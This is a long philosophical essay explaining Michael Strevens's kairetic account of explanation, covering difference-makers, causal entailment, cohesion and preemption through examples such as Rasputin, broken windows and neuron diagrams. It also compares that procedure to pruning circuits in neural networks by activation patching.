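# Strevens's kairetic account of explanation and the pruning of neural network circuits

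## What problem is the kairetic account meant to solve?

The kairetic account is a theory of scientific explanation that Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, introduced in a 2004 paper and developed at length in his book *Depth* (2008). Like most recent theories of explanation, it is causal, so explaining an event means describing how its causes brought it about. Strevens adds that an explanation should include only the causes that made a difference to whether the event occurred, and should describe them no more exactly than necessary. Philosophers call the thing being explained, whether an event or a regularity, the *explanandum*.

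The kairetic account is meant to solve the puzzle of why some causal influences on an event are irrelevant to explaining it. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) gives the example of an Ottoman sultan who dies after two conspirators poison his wine, while a very heavy courtier is nearby. The courtier's body exerts a gravitational pull on the molecules in the reaction that kills the sultan. Had he weighed a little less, those molecules would have moved along slightly different paths, so he influenced the death. The furniture influenced it in the same way. Yet the courtier's weight doesn't help explain why the sultan died.

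A *causal influence*, in this sense, is any physical effect of one thing on another, even one that changes only how something happens. Every event has a great many causal influences, but its explanation includes only a few of them, so an account of explanation needs a way to pick out those few.

### Rasputin

Setting a threshold to exclude influences as small as the courtier's pull does not solve the problem, as Strevens's best-known example shows. Assassins poison and then shoot Rasputin, the Russian mystic, but he survives both and finally drowns. The drowning explains his death, but the poison does not, because it failed to kill him.

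The poison had a strong physical influence, though. It acted on the man's whole body, so he entered the water in a different physical state than if he had not been poisoned, and he presumably drowned somewhat differently. If one could rank every physical influence on the death by size, the poison might come near the top, and the ranking would not show that it was irrelevant.

Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, makes the same point with a diagram of the kind that philosophers of causation use, in which circles called "neurons" (unrelated to the artificial neurons discussed below) fire and set off or block one another. Neurons A and C fire together. C sets off D, and D sets off E. A would have set off E through B, but C blocks B. So E fires because of C, and A is an unused backup. Now suppose that firing neurons also give off radiation, and that A's radiation makes E fire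 green where it would otherwise have fired red. A now has considerable influence on E by any reasonable measure, but it still has nothing to do with why E fired. Hall concludes, in agreement with Strevens, that relations of influence are too crude to support the distinctions that explanations need.

Both the poison and A's radiation affect *how* the explanandum occurs but not *whether* it occurs. Strevens puts this contrast at the centre of his theory in *Depth* (2011), a short summary for *The Montréal Review* of his book of the same name. A *difference-maker* is an influence that affects whether the explanandum occurs.

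The contrast only makes sense if the explanandum is a state of affairs rather than a concrete event. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens notes that "the breaking of the jar" could refer to either. The concrete event includes the exact path of every shard, so a different path would have meant a different event, whereas the state of affairs obtains however the shards fly. Almost every influence, including the courtier's gravity, is essential to the concrete event, since without it precisely this event would not have happened, but most are not essential to the state of affairs. Strevens takes ordinary explanations, and most scientific ones, to be about states of affairs.

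It follows that nothing is a difference-maker in itself. If someone asks why E fired green, A becomes part of the answer.

### Two factors: influence and relevance

Strevens accepts a crude, broad notion of causal influence that includes the poison, then applies a second test to exclude it from the explanation. A theorist could instead build a finer theory of causation, on which the poison is not a cause of the death and everything that does count as a cause is explanatory. A review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts Strevens's "two-factor" approach with one-factor theories, on which every causal influence on an event is part of its full explanation.

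For the first factor, Strevens assumes that fundamental physics settles what influences what, and he does not commit to a philosophical theory of what influence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists three theories that he regards as equally suitable. On a conserved-quantity theory, influence is roughly a matter of passing on something like energy or momentum. On a counterfactual theory, one event influences another if varying the first would have varied the second. On an interventionist theory, the variation has to come from a suitable manipulation. His account can use any of them because the second factor determines which influences are relevant to an explanation.

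That second factor is the kairetic procedure itself. In outline, it starts with a true description of influences that together produced the explanandum, then removes or loosens every part that isn't needed for producing it. Strevens's discussion of a case similar to Rasputin's illustrates how this excludes the poison. The grand vizier poisons the sultan, who survives but the next day slips on a piece of broken jar and breaks his neck. If the poison did not kill him, then something it needed in order to kill was missing, perhaps because he had taken an antidote or had drunk the poisoned wine on a full stomach. Any description in which the poison leads to death would have to deny that fact, and so would be false. A description in which the slip leads to death needs no such falsehood. Hall accepts this diagnosis but argues that the official definitions in *Depth* fail to exclude neuron A.

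This division of labour implies that ordinary causal claims are already explanatory. On Strevens's view, "aspirin relieves headaches" is not a basic causal fact from which explanations might later be built. It means that aspirin passes the second test, applied to an enormously detailed web of physical influence that the speaker knows almost nothing about. Strevens thus reverses the order of most theories, which work out first what caused what and then what explains what.

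This arrangement is attractive partly because it keeps the theory of explanation out of a long, unresolved dispute about the nature of causation. Its drawback is that it relies heavily on physics, whose laws must fix every causal connection. Strevens acknowledges this requirement in *Mackie Remixed* and thinks the laws can meet it, but he does not argue for that view there.

### The name, and what kind of thing an explanation is

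"Kairetic" comes from the Greek *kairos*, which Strevens glosses as a decisive point. The decisive influences are the ones the theory keeps.

By "explanation" Strevens means a set of facts in the world, whether or not anyone has discovered them, rather than the act of telling somebody why a thing happened. A scientist can be wrong about an explanation in this sense, and how easily an audience can follow it is a separate matter. Strevens allows that a philosopher of explanation may study the conventions by which scientists communicate, but as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion, to get a clearer view of the stars. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) quotes that comparison as a clear statement of the outlook it opposes.

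The reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews see a tension here. Strevens describes his project as purely descriptive, with scientific practice as its main evidence, but what we observe in scientific practice is scientists communicating. The reviewers also point out that the Rasputin story, which *Depth* relies on throughout, is a thought experiment and not part of scientific practice. They suspect that the book is really about which explanations people *ought* to give. This seems fair, though it counts more against calling the project descriptive than against the theory. The reviewers think intuition and logical analysis suit an account of explanatory facts better than a survey of practice would.

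### Why not use a simpler test of relevance?

Other philosophers had already proposed ways to pick out the relevant causes, and *Depth* considers tests based on probability, counterfactuals and manipulation before introducing its own.

Papineau (1985) describes the probabilistic test, on which one event helps to explain another if it made the other more probable. On this view, smoking can explain a case of lung cancer even though most smokers never develop it. The poisoned sultan is a problem for this test, because the poison in his wine raised the probability that he would die, but he died of a broken neck. A defender can reply that this description leaves out the antidote, and that poison doesn't raise the probability of death among people who have taken the antidote. This repair is reasonable, but if the process is deterministic and we keep adding facts in this way, every probability ends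 up at zero or one. Saying that the poison raised the probability of death then means only that the death would not have happened without the poison, which is a different test.

That test is the counterfactual one, usually associated with the philosopher David Lewis. In its simple form, an event made a difference to an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Strevens imagines a prince who smashes a valuable jar by hurling a cannonball at it. The sultan's mother is standing by with another cannonball, and she would certainly have broken the jar if the prince had failed. Since the jar would have broken without the prince's throw, the test implies that his throw made no difference, even though his ball broke the jar.

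Lewis and others answered with more elaborate counterfactual theories. Strevens does not claim that all of them fail on this case, but he objects that the complications are unnecessary. The simple test removes the throw from the entire actual situation, in which the mother is waiting. If the throw is instead removed from a smaller description that is true, is sufficient for the breaking and leaves out the mother, the breaking no longer follows, so the throw counts as a cause. Strevens found this idea in the work of John Mackie, who held that a cause is a non-redundant part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. But Mackie did not apply the idea to backups. He accepted that a crime's perpetrators did not cause it, in the relevant sense, if their boss had others ready to commit it.

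The manipulationist or interventionist test, which the philosopher James Woodward developed most fully, replaces "what would have happened" with "what would happen under an ideal experiment". Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, gives the basic idea. An intervention on A with respect to B alters A without directly altering B or any of B's causes, apart from those that are also effects of A. If B then changes, A is a cause of B. The test handles the case of the waiting mother, provided the experimenter may hold other things fixed, because the jar survives when the mother is kept from throwing and the prince's throw is removed.

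A harder case of Strevens's shows how much the result then depends on the choice of what to hold fixed. The prince and the mother both throw a ball at a jar. Her aim is perfect and his is bad, but the balls collide in the air, sending hers off course and knocking his into the jar. Suppose an experimenter uses only three variables: whether the prince throws, whether the mother throws, and whether the jar breaks. If the mother throws, the jar breaks whether or not the prince throws. If she doesn't, the jar survives whether or not he throws. Manipulating the prince's throw therefore makes no difference, yet his ball broke the jar. The experimenter can get the right answer by adding a fourth variable, whether the mother's ball reaches the jar, and holding it at "no" even when nothing is in the ball's way. But nothing in the test requires adding this variable. Strevens's approach needs no special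 handling for this case, because showing that the prince's throw is redundant would require asserting, falsely, that nothing interfered with the mother's ball.

Marcellesi goes further and argues that the interventionist theory of explanation fails to solve the relevance problem, even though this was one of its explicit aims, and that the kairetic account solves it with one minor change. This supports Strevens, but many philosophers still prefer interventionism.

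The 2004 *Noûs* paper, "The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified—Causally", also draws on the unification account, which holds that to explain an event is to show that it belongs to a pattern found throughout the world. According to AcaWiki's summary, Strevens borrowed technical apparatus from that tradition, along with its interest in generality, and used them in a theory that remains causal. *Mackie Remixed* applied the result to the meaning of causal claims in 2007, and *Depth* presented the full theory in 2008.

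### Neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar relevance problem. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple parts. A *component* is any part that a researcher treats as a unit, such as a neuron, a filter, an attention head or a connection. For each input, a component computes a number or a list of numbers, called its *activation*. Nearly every component has some effect on the exact output, much as nearly every body in the palace had some effect on the sultan's death. To find out which components matter, researchers use *patching*, which means replacing a component's activation with another value, such as zero, an average or its value on a different input, and observing how the output changes. A *circuit* is a subset of components that researchers think produces a given behaviour, and they often look for the smallest such subset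 by pruning away the other components. This looks much like Strevens's procedure, which also begins with everything that had an influence and removes what made no difference. Philosophers do not appear to have worked out the comparison in detail, so it has to be made from the two procedures themselves. Is a circuit pruned to its minimum an explanation in Strevens's sense?

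## How does the procedure remove what makes no difference?

The kairetic procedure starts with a set of true statements about an event's causes and trims it for as long as the event still follows from what remains. Much of the technical work is in defining "follows".

### Causal models

Strevens calls such a set of statements a *causal model*. One can derive from the model that the explanandum occurred, and the model is *veridical* if every statement in it is true. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, notes that these models typically contain three kinds of statement. Some give initial conditions, such as where a prince stood and how hard he threw his cannonball. Others state laws connecting those conditions to the outcome. The rest rule out interference, because the laws alone usually don't guarantee the outcome. For example, the law of gravity doesn't guarantee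 that a cup will fall, since the cup may be on a table.

A valid derivation of an event may not explain it, because the premises may describe things that did not cause it. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the standard example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the position of the sun, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, for example, the two are equal, so one can infer a ten-metre shadow from a ten-metre pole or the reverse. Both calculations are correct, but only the one from the pole's height is an explanation, because the shadow does not cause the height.

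Strevens therefore requires the model to *causally entail* the explanandum, meaning that the steps of the derivation must follow the process that produced the explanandum. The derivation from pole to shadow follows the sunlight past the top of the pole and down to the ground. No process runs from the shadow back to the pole, so the reverse derivation does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as requiring the derivation to "mirror" the causal influences, and comments that Strevens leaves mirroring largely intuitive.

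*Depth* does offer a more formal definition of causal entailment, which Hall quotes. It begins with concrete events, whose every physical detail is fixed. A causal law connects a property P of one event with a property Q of another, and has roughly the form "if c has P, and background conditions Z hold, then e has Q". A derivation that applies such a law to the fact that c has P, and concludes that e has Q, is a causal entailment, and so is any chain of such derivations. Most explanations use less specific statements, such as "A heavy ball hit the jar", which could be true in countless fully specific ways, called its *realizers*. For these statements, Strevens adds that every realizer of the premises must causally entail some realizer of the conclusion. Hall doubts that this definition is strong enough.

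Besides backward derivations, the requirement excludes inferences between events that no causal process connects. In one of Strevens's examples, a sultan orders that horns on both sides of the Bosphorus always sound at the same time. The soldiers on each shore assemble when they hear their own horn, and the sound doesn't carry across the water. If the European horn sounds, one can reliably infer that the soldiers in Asia will assemble. But no causal process leads from that horn to those soldiers, so the inference is not a causal entailment and the European horn is not part of the explanation.

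A purely logical trick makes the requirement look even more necessary. Suppose that a vizier kills the sultan by poisoning his wine, and that a courtier happened to sneeze beforehand. In a model that contains the statement "the vizier poisoned the wine", we can replace that statement with two others: "the courtier sneezed" and "either the courtier did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". Both are true, and together they imply the poisoning, and so the death. Without the statement about the sneeze, the death no longer follows. The same trick would make any fact essential to deriving any event. Requiring each statement to describe some influence on the death wouldn't help, because the sneeze presumably had a minute physical influence on it. Strevens replies that the step from the sneeze to the poisoning is purely logical and corresponds to no physical process.

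He also explains why the entailment must be causal for every realizer, not just for some. In his example, the sultan's mother resolves to smash a jar with a cannonball if it is still whole in ten minutes, but the prince smashes it before then. Her resolution and her perfect aim guaranteed that the jar would break, but her resolution did not cause it to break. A model that relies on the resolution alone covers both the case where she throws the ball and the case where someone else breaks the jar first. It fails the test because her resolution causes the breaking only when she throws.

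### Deleting statements

The simplest version of the procedure, which Strevens calls *eliminative*, starts with a veridical causal model and deletes its statements one at a time. If the remaining statements still causally entail the explanandum, what the deleted statement described made no difference, and the statement stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. The process ends when every remaining statement is needed for the entailment.

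Deleting a statement from a model leaves open whether it is true, rather than asserting that it is false. Strevens illustrates this with the gravity acting on the prince's cannonball. Deleting gravity from the model leaves its strength unspecified instead of setting it to zero, so gravity could be strong enough to bring the ball down long before it reaches the jar. It therefore no longer follows that the jar breaks, and gravity counts as a difference-maker.

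An invented example with numbers shows how far deletion can go. Someone throws a red rock at a window. The rock has a mass of 0.5 kg and travels at 10 m/s. Momentum is mass multiplied by speed, so the rock's momentum is 5 kg m/s. Suppose, more neatly than with real glass, that this window breaks if something hits it with a momentum of 2 kg m/s or more, and otherwise survives. A causal model of the breaking could contain these statements:

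- The rock is red.
- The rock has a mass of 0.5 kg.
- The rock flies towards the window at 10 m/s.
- Nothing slows or deflects it.
- A rock's momentum is its mass multiplied by its speed.
- The window breaks when a rock hits it with a momentum of 2 kg m/s or more.

If we delete the colour, the breaking still follows, so the colour made no difference. If we delete the mass, the breaking no longer follows, because the rock might have a mass of only 0.1 kg, which would give it a momentum of 1. The speed has to stay too, because a 0.5 kg rock at 2 m/s would also have a momentum of 1. The eliminative procedure thus counts a mass of exactly 0.5 kg and a speed of exactly 10 m/s as difference-makers.

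This is only half right, because the rock's mass mattered but its exact value did not. A rock of 0.6 kg would also have broken the window. Deletion cannot capture that, because it has to keep or drop each statement whole. Its results also depend on how the facts are divided into statements, and they should not. If the model had contained the single statement "the rock is red and has a mass of 0.5 kg", deleting the colour would have meant deleting the mass too, so redness would have counted as a difference-maker.

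### Weakening statements

Strevens fixes this by letting weaker statements replace stronger ones. He imagines a model in which the sultan's mother breaks a jar with a cannonball of exactly 2 kg. Deleting the weight would allow a ball of 2 grams, which would not break the jar. But "2 kg" can be weakened to "between 1 and 10 kg", with an upper limit because she could not throw a much heavier ball. Her throwing a fairly heavy ball made a difference to whether the jar broke, but the ball's exact weight did not. Deleting a statement is then the extreme case of weakening it, where no content is left.

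In the window example, if we keep the speed at 10 m/s, we can weaken the mass to "at least 0.2 kg", because 0.2 times 10 is 2. If we instead keep the mass at 0.5 kg, we can weaken the speed to "at least 4 m/s", but we cannot make both changes together.

| Description of the rock | Lowest momentum it allows (kg m/s) | Does the breaking follow? |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 kg, exactly 10 m/s | 5 | yes |
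| at least 0.2 kg, exactly 10 m/s | 2 | yes |
| exactly 0.5 kg, at least 4 m/s | 2 | yes |
| at least 0.2 kg, at least 4 m/s | 0.8 | no |
| at least 0.4 kg, at least 5 m/s | 2 | yes |
| momentum of at least 2 kg m/s | 2 | yes |

Weakening the mass and the speed separately therefore leads to different stopping points, depending on which is weakened and by how much. Every description in the table that works is a special case of the last one, "The momentum is at least 2." That description follows from the original mass and speed, and it still entails the breaking. It also covers rocks that the separate ranges leave out, such as a 2 kg rock at 1.5 m/s. A lower threshold would include rocks that bounce off. So having enough momentum made the difference, and the rock's mass and speed mattered only because they gave it that momentum.

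The other statements can be weakened too. "Nothing slows or deflects the rock" is stronger than necessary, because a moth could have hit the rock on its way and the window would still have broken. The model requires only that nothing kept the rock from arriving with a momentum of at least 2.

Hall discusses a similar rock and agrees that its mass matters and its colour hardly does. He prefers to consider which variations on the throw would still have broken the window, whereas Strevens weakens descriptions, but Hall regards this as a minor difference of emphasis.

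Weakening also changes the verdict in a case that has long divided philosophers. Two guards throw their scimitars at an intruder at the same moment, and each blade pierces the heart with enough force to kill. Deletion alone counts each throw as a cause of the death, because each is indispensable in a model that leaves out the other. But when Strevens weakens the description of either throw, removing the exact path and the exact damage, he gets the same description both times, which is that somebody threw a scimitar, it struck the heart and it did massive damage. That description is sufficient for the death and equally true of both throws, so it doesn't settle which throw was the cause. Strevens thinks this captures people's ambivalence about such cases. It seems a better result than a flat yes or no, though it means the procedure can leave a question about a particular cause unanswered.

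### Kernels and standalone explanations

The full version, the *optimizing procedure*, relies on a definition of *abstraction* that the reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews set out. One causal model is an abstraction of another if all its statements follow from statements in the other and it refers only to causal influences that the other includes. An abstraction of a true model is therefore always true, so weakening "0.5 kg" to "at least 0.2 kg" can lose information but cannot introduce a mistake.

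The procedure selects the abstraction of the starting model that best combines generality, cohesion and accuracy. *Generality* is how wide a range of possible systems a model is true of. A model that requires a momentum of at least 2 is true of far more possible throws than one that specifies a half-kilogram rock at 10 m/s. *Cohesion* limits how much those possible systems may differ from one another. Without it, one could weaken "a rock hit the window" to "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window". *Accuracy* is how closely what the model entails matches the explanandum. In the window example the match is perfect, so accuracy doesn't have to be traded against the other two.

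The procedure selects a model called an *explanatory kernel*, in which everything is a difference-maker. The kernel for the broken window contains only two statements, that something hit the window with a momentum of at least 2 kg m/s and that the window was of a kind that breaks when hit that hard.

This may sound empty, since saying that a window broke because it was the kind of window that breaks explains little. Potochnik's *Explanation and Understanding*, which criticises other parts of the account, describes Strevens's answer. Strevens calls an explanation *standalone* if it is sufficient by itself for understanding the event. The simplest standalone explanations are single kernels, but an event has many, and they can be extended in two ways. *Elongation* traces the difference-makers further back in time, for instance to the quarrel that led someone to throw the rock. Strevens regards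 going back as far as possible as a kind of ideal, but he does not think full understanding requires it. *Deepening*, which he treats as compulsory, shows how the laws in the explanation arise from lower-level processes. For the window, it would mean showing how a blow of that momentum starts cracks and makes them spread through the glass. An explanation may still cite a high-level law, provided that the law summarises the underlying physics.

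An explanation can be deep in this sense and still leave things out. The physics of cracking explains why a momentum of 2 is enough, without using more information about the rock than the kernel already contains.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation of Strevens, an everyday explanation such as "a rock hit it hard" is correct if it corresponds to something that would survive this trimming, whether or not anyone could do the trimming.

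### Changing the explanandum

All of this trimming was relative to one explanandum, that the window broke. Suppose someone asks instead why it broke into a particular pattern of seven long cracks, and that this pattern appears only when a rock of 0.45 to 0.55 kg hits within a centimetre of the actual spot at 9 to 11 m/s.

"The momentum is at least 2" no longer entails the explanandum. Even "the momentum is exactly 5" would not be enough, since a 1 kg rock at 5 m/s has the same momentum and would crack the glass differently. The kernel must now include the mass and speed separately, each within a narrow range. The point of impact, which the first kernel omitted, becomes a difference-maker, but the colour still does not.

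If the explanandum is made more and more specific, it eventually becomes the concrete event, and the procedure then removes almost nothing. In an everyday example from Weatherson, Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs that somebody bought at midday. The time of purchase is irrelevant to why Sam is sick, but it might matter to why Sam is sick at this hour rather than another.

The person asking the question, not the procedure, selects the explanandum, so two people who disagree about whether a detail matters may be explaining different things.

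How much the procedure can remove also depends on the system. Strevens's chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection *Levels of Explanation* (2024) is about models that work despite leaving out nearly all the small-scale detail. An ecologist's model might predict 300 rabbits next year from figures for the population, births and predation. According to Strevens, the ecologist means that there will very likely be about 300. Whether a certain fox was near a certain rabbit one morning can easily affect whether there are 300 rabbits or 299, so an explanation of the exact number would need to include it, but an explanation of why there are about 300 may be able to leave it out.

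Strevens calls a large-scale behaviour *semi-detached* if one can derive it accurately from large-scale facts alone and those facts are difference-makers for it. He is puzzled that so many systems behave this way. Rabbit and fox populations, for example, change only through individual births and deaths, which depend on the kind of detail that population models omit. Scientists' purposes help determine how close a prediction has to be, but whether the small details cancel out depends on the animals themselves. If the details didn't cancel out, a model without them would be missing difference-makers, and a preference for simplicity would not make it a good explanation.

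### Explaining regularities

An economist or biologist may explain a system's state with almost no reference to its initial conditions, by showing that the state is a stable equilibrium the system would have reached from any starting point. Some philosophers have concluded that such an explanation cannot be causal, because it describes neither the actual starting point nor the path from there. Strevens replies that a causal explanation should leave out the path because it made no difference to where the system ended up. The remaining explanation describes the system's dynamics abstractly, with just enough causal information to show that every path leads to the same place.

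Explaining a regularity, such as why windows of this kind break whenever rocks hit them with a momentum of at least 2, takes one more step. According to the reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens takes the kernel for any single instance and removes the initial conditions specific to that instance, such as the fact that this rock was thrown at this window. What remains is the causal *mechanism*, which explains the regularity. Explaining one breakage and explaining why such windows break in general therefore involve the same mechanism.

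Many regularities concern a mechanism that their wording does not describe. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that a causal generalization is about one particular "target" mechanism, which the context fixes even if scientists know little about how it works. "Ravens are black" is about the natural process that colours ravens, so bleaching a raven white does not refute it. But being a raven may play no direct part in that process. Presumably it depends on genes and pigments, and a complete account of it would not need the word "raven".

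The explanation therefore needs a statement that connects ravens with the pigments. Strevens calls such a statement a *basing generalization*, and the reviewers give "all water is H2O" as an example. For ravens it would be something like "all ravens have the genes for black pigment". The explanation of why ravens are black then combines this generalization with the mechanism by which the genes produce black feathers.

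Not just any true generalization will do. Strevens requires *entanglement*, which the reviewers define as follows. A property F is entangled with a property P if two conditions hold:

- It is true, over a wide enough range of cases, that everything with F has P.
- It is not true that a thing with F would still have had P if it had lacked F.

All ravens are made of atoms, for example, but a bird that was not a raven would be too, so being a raven is not entangled with being made of atoms. Being a raven does seem to be entangled with having the pigment genes, because a bird of another species might well have lacked them.

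The reviewers point out that this relation is fairly weak, since F need not be responsible for P in any way. For example, being a raven need not *cause* a bird to have the genes. Strevens therefore presents entanglement as a new explanatory relation alongside causation. The kairetic account still explains single events causally, but its explanations of regularities may depend on a link that is not causal.

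Strevens (2010), in *The Explanatory Role of Irreducible Properties*, adds that some properties in the higher-level sciences help to explain things even though they cannot be defined in the vocabulary of physics. He argues that they do so because of their *extension* (the set of things that have them) or something close to it. If he is right, "raven" helps the explanation because it picks out the right birds, and a physical description that picked out more or less the same birds would explain their colour equally well.

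### When the outcome is only probable

Strevens relaxes the requirement that the causal model guarantee the explanandum when the explanation is probabilistic. The least detailed causal story then only has to make the outcome highly probable. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and gets between 450 and 550 heads. If coin tossing is deterministic, a model with the exact speed and spin of every toss would entail the exact number of heads. If we replace these details with a probability of one half for each toss, the chance of a result in that range is still over 99 per cent, so the speeds and spins contributed almost nothing to explaining why the result fell there.

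Strevens applies the same reasoning to natural selection. An animal may die through a deterministic process because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time, but biologists still explain the spread of a trait by the better odds of survival it gives. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that a probabilistic explanation is often better than a deterministic one, sometimes even when the process is deterministic. He also holds that the size of the probability affects how good the explanation is, so a model that gave the coin's result only a 60 per cent chance would explain it less well.

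## Why may an explanation not combine unlike causes?

The kairetic procedure prefers a weaker description of the causes to a stronger one, as long as the event still follows. "A rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker than "a rock hit the window", and it still entails that the window broke if the boom is loud enough. Adding a bomb would make it weaker still. Without some limit, the best explanation of any broken window would be a list of everything that can break windows, even though only one item on the list was present. Strevens calls this the *disjunction problem*, after the logical term for an "or" statement.

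Weatherson calls it the Goldilocks problem, because the difficulty is to say why a description of middling strength is just right. He asks why Sam is vomiting, and offers three true statements:

- Sam either ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka.
- Sam ate a carton of raw eggs.
- Sam ate a carton of raw eggs that somebody bought at midday.

"Eggs" seems to be the best explanation, since "eggs or vodka" is too weak and "eggs bought at midday" is too strong. But the usual ideas about explanation favour one extreme or the other. If explaining an event means locating it in the causal structure of the world, more detail should be better, and Weatherson notes that David Lewis accepted this result. On Lewis's view, the version with the time of purchase is the best explanation, and people leave the time out for practical reasons. If explaining an event means fitting it into a wide pattern,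 "eggs or vodka" should be best, because it covers the most cases.

A simple rule for dropping unnecessary detail still allows unlike causes to be combined. Under this rule, a weaker statement is better if the outcome would still have happened with the weaker statement true and the stronger one false. Sam would have been just as sick if the eggs had come from a morning shopping trip, so the rule correctly drops the time of the trip. But if "eggs or vodka" had been true and "eggs" false, Sam would have drunk the vodka and been sick anyway, so the rule wrongly drops the eggs too.

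The limit has to apply to the causes themselves, because banning the word "or" doesn't work either. In *Cohesive proportionality*, Rubenstein (2023) coins the word "gred" for anything that is either red or green. A ban on "or" would allow "The tile is gred", which combines two colours that seem not to belong together, and exclude "The tile is red or orange", which seems harmless.

### Cohesion and contiguity

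Strevens sets the limit by requiring a causal model to be cohesive. He proposes that a model is cohesive if its realizers form a contiguous set, one that is all in one piece, in a space of causal similarity. The numbers between 0 and 1 form a contiguous set. If we also include the numbers between 2 and 3, the set is in two pieces, because we cannot get from one to the other without passing through numbers outside the set.

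Nobody has mapped causal similarity, so Strevens offers a working test that he calls *dynamic contiguity*. The test uses a space in which every point represents one complete state of a system. As the system changes, its state traces a thread through the space. A model passes if the threads of all its concrete realizers, traced from the causes to the outcome, together form one unbroken bundle. The reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for causal contiguity, while Weatherson treats it as Strevens's definition of cohesion.

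Hall gives a reason for comparing whole processes instead of their starting points. In Hall's example, two launches of a projectile are nearly identical. In one, the projectile hits a window and breaks it. In the other, it misses but breaks the sound barrier, and the boom shatters the glass. These should count as quite different ways of breaking a window, but the difference appears only in the later parts of the two processes.

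A contiguous set can still have very dissimilar members. The window in the earlier example breaks when a rock hits it with a momentum of at least 2 kg m/s. A 2 kg rock moving at 1 m/s has just enough momentum, and so does a 0.1 kg rock moving at 20 m/s. The set containing both is contiguous because we can get from the first to the second by making the rock gradually lighter and faster, through 1 kg at 2 m/s, 0.5 kg at 4 m/s and 0.2 kg at 10 m/s, and every rock along the way breaks the window.

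Weatherson makes the same point with two other descriptions. "Suzy threw a brick at the window at between 5 and 30 mph" covers gentle and violent throws, but a chain of slightly different throws connects them. "Either Billy or Suzy threw a brick at exactly 2π mph" allows only one speed, yet its realizers arguably form two separate groups, one for each thrower. Contiguity therefore doesn't limit how different the realizers may be. Even the set of all possible causal processes is perfectly contiguous, although it includes processes as different as any can be.

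The two parts of the theory seem to give the right answer in Sam's case. The preference for weaker premises removes the time of purchase from the explanation. Cohesion then prevents "eggs" from becoming "eggs or vodka" because, according to Weatherson, that description covers cases where the eggs cause the vomiting and cases where the vodka does, but no intermediate cases.

There may be cases in between, though, because "eggs or vodka" is also true if Sam has both. A series of cases could begin with Sam eating a carton of eggs and drinking no vodka. Each later case adds a sip of vodka until Sam drinks a whole bottle, and then each removes a spoonful of eggs until none are left. In every case Sam has a full carton or a full bottle, so the description stays true and Sam still gets sick. The cases therefore seem to form one connected set. A defender could reply that eggs and alcohol upset the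 stomach by different processes, but both processes take place when Sam has both, and their relative contributions change gradually.

A stricter requirement would exclude this case. Rubenstein regards being in one piece as only a starting point, since two islands joined by a narrow bridge are in one piece. One of the alternatives he mentions is *convexity*, which requires a set to contain everything that lies between any two of its members. "Eggs or vodka", as Weatherson states it, isn't convex, because it doesn't cover half a carton of eggs with half a bottle of vodka, which lies between a full carton alone and a full bottle alone. The window explanation does meet the requirement. Halfway between the slow lump and the fast pebble is a rock of 1.05 kg at 10.5 m/s, which has a momentum of about 11 kg m/s and easily breaks the glass, and the same holds for any other pair of rocks with enough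 momentum. However, convexity requires facts about which cases lie between which others, and plain contiguity requires less.

The reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews object that *Depth* supplies no measure of cohesion. The procedure is supposed to find the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, which suggests that cohesion comes in degrees, but the definition makes it look like a property that a model either has or lacks. Weatherson's presentation removes the tension by requiring every acceptable explanation to be cohesive and ranking only the models that are. That is easier to apply, but then even a very large gain in generality could never make up for a small gap in the set.

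Even a cohesive description may seem too general. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives pairs such as "Socrates's drinking the hemlock caused his death" and "Socrates's drinking some poison caused his death". The hemlock version seems at least as good, although the poison version is more general and not obviously a disjunction. "Lucy's dropping that rock" also seems a better explanation of a ruined sandcastle than "the propulsion of some object with suitable momentum". If explanations always had to use the more general description, they would not mention particular people, and much of the connection between causing something and being responsible for it would be lost. Strevens could answer that hemlock and Lucy are legitimate parts of a fuller explanation, but the kernel for the sandcastle wouldn't mention Lucy.

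### Preemption

Cohesion also bears on *preemption*, in which the actual cause of an event stops a backup cause that would otherwise have produced it. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens handled such cases without cohesion, relying on the rule that every statement in a causal model must be true. The same rule excludes the poison when the sultan dies of a broken neck.

One of Strevens's cases shows how far this rule extends. A prince throws a cannonball at a jar, and the sultan's mother throws hers immediately afterwards. Both are on target and nothing interferes with either ball, but the prince's arrives first and breaks the jar. The mother's throw is not a cause of the breaking, although a true description of it might seem sufficient for the breaking. Her ball can break the jar only if the jar is in place when the ball arrives, and by then the jar is in pieces, so the necessary statement about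 the jar is false.

Hall's diagram of five neurons resists this treatment. C makes E fire by way of D, and also blocks B, through which A would otherwise have made E fire. A derivation that goes from A through B to E would contain the false statement that B fired, so the rule about true statements excludes it. Hall therefore constructs a model that doesn't mention whether B fired:

- A fires at time 0.
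- The five neurons have the connections just described.
- Nothing outside the network interferes.
- Neurons obey certain laws about when they fire and how their signals travel.

All four statements are true, and they entail that E fires at time 2. E fires because of D if C fires, and because of B if C doesn't. Without the statement about A, it no longer follows that E fires, because A and C might both fail to fire. So A is an essential part of a true model. Strevens can exclude it only by showing that the entailment is not causal.

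One might object that this derivation considers two alternatives, C firing and C not firing, which no physical process does. Hall answers that nobody has to derive the conclusion that way. He adds that Strevens isn't yet entitled to say which derivations mirror the causal process, since the definition of causal entailment was supposed to settle that.

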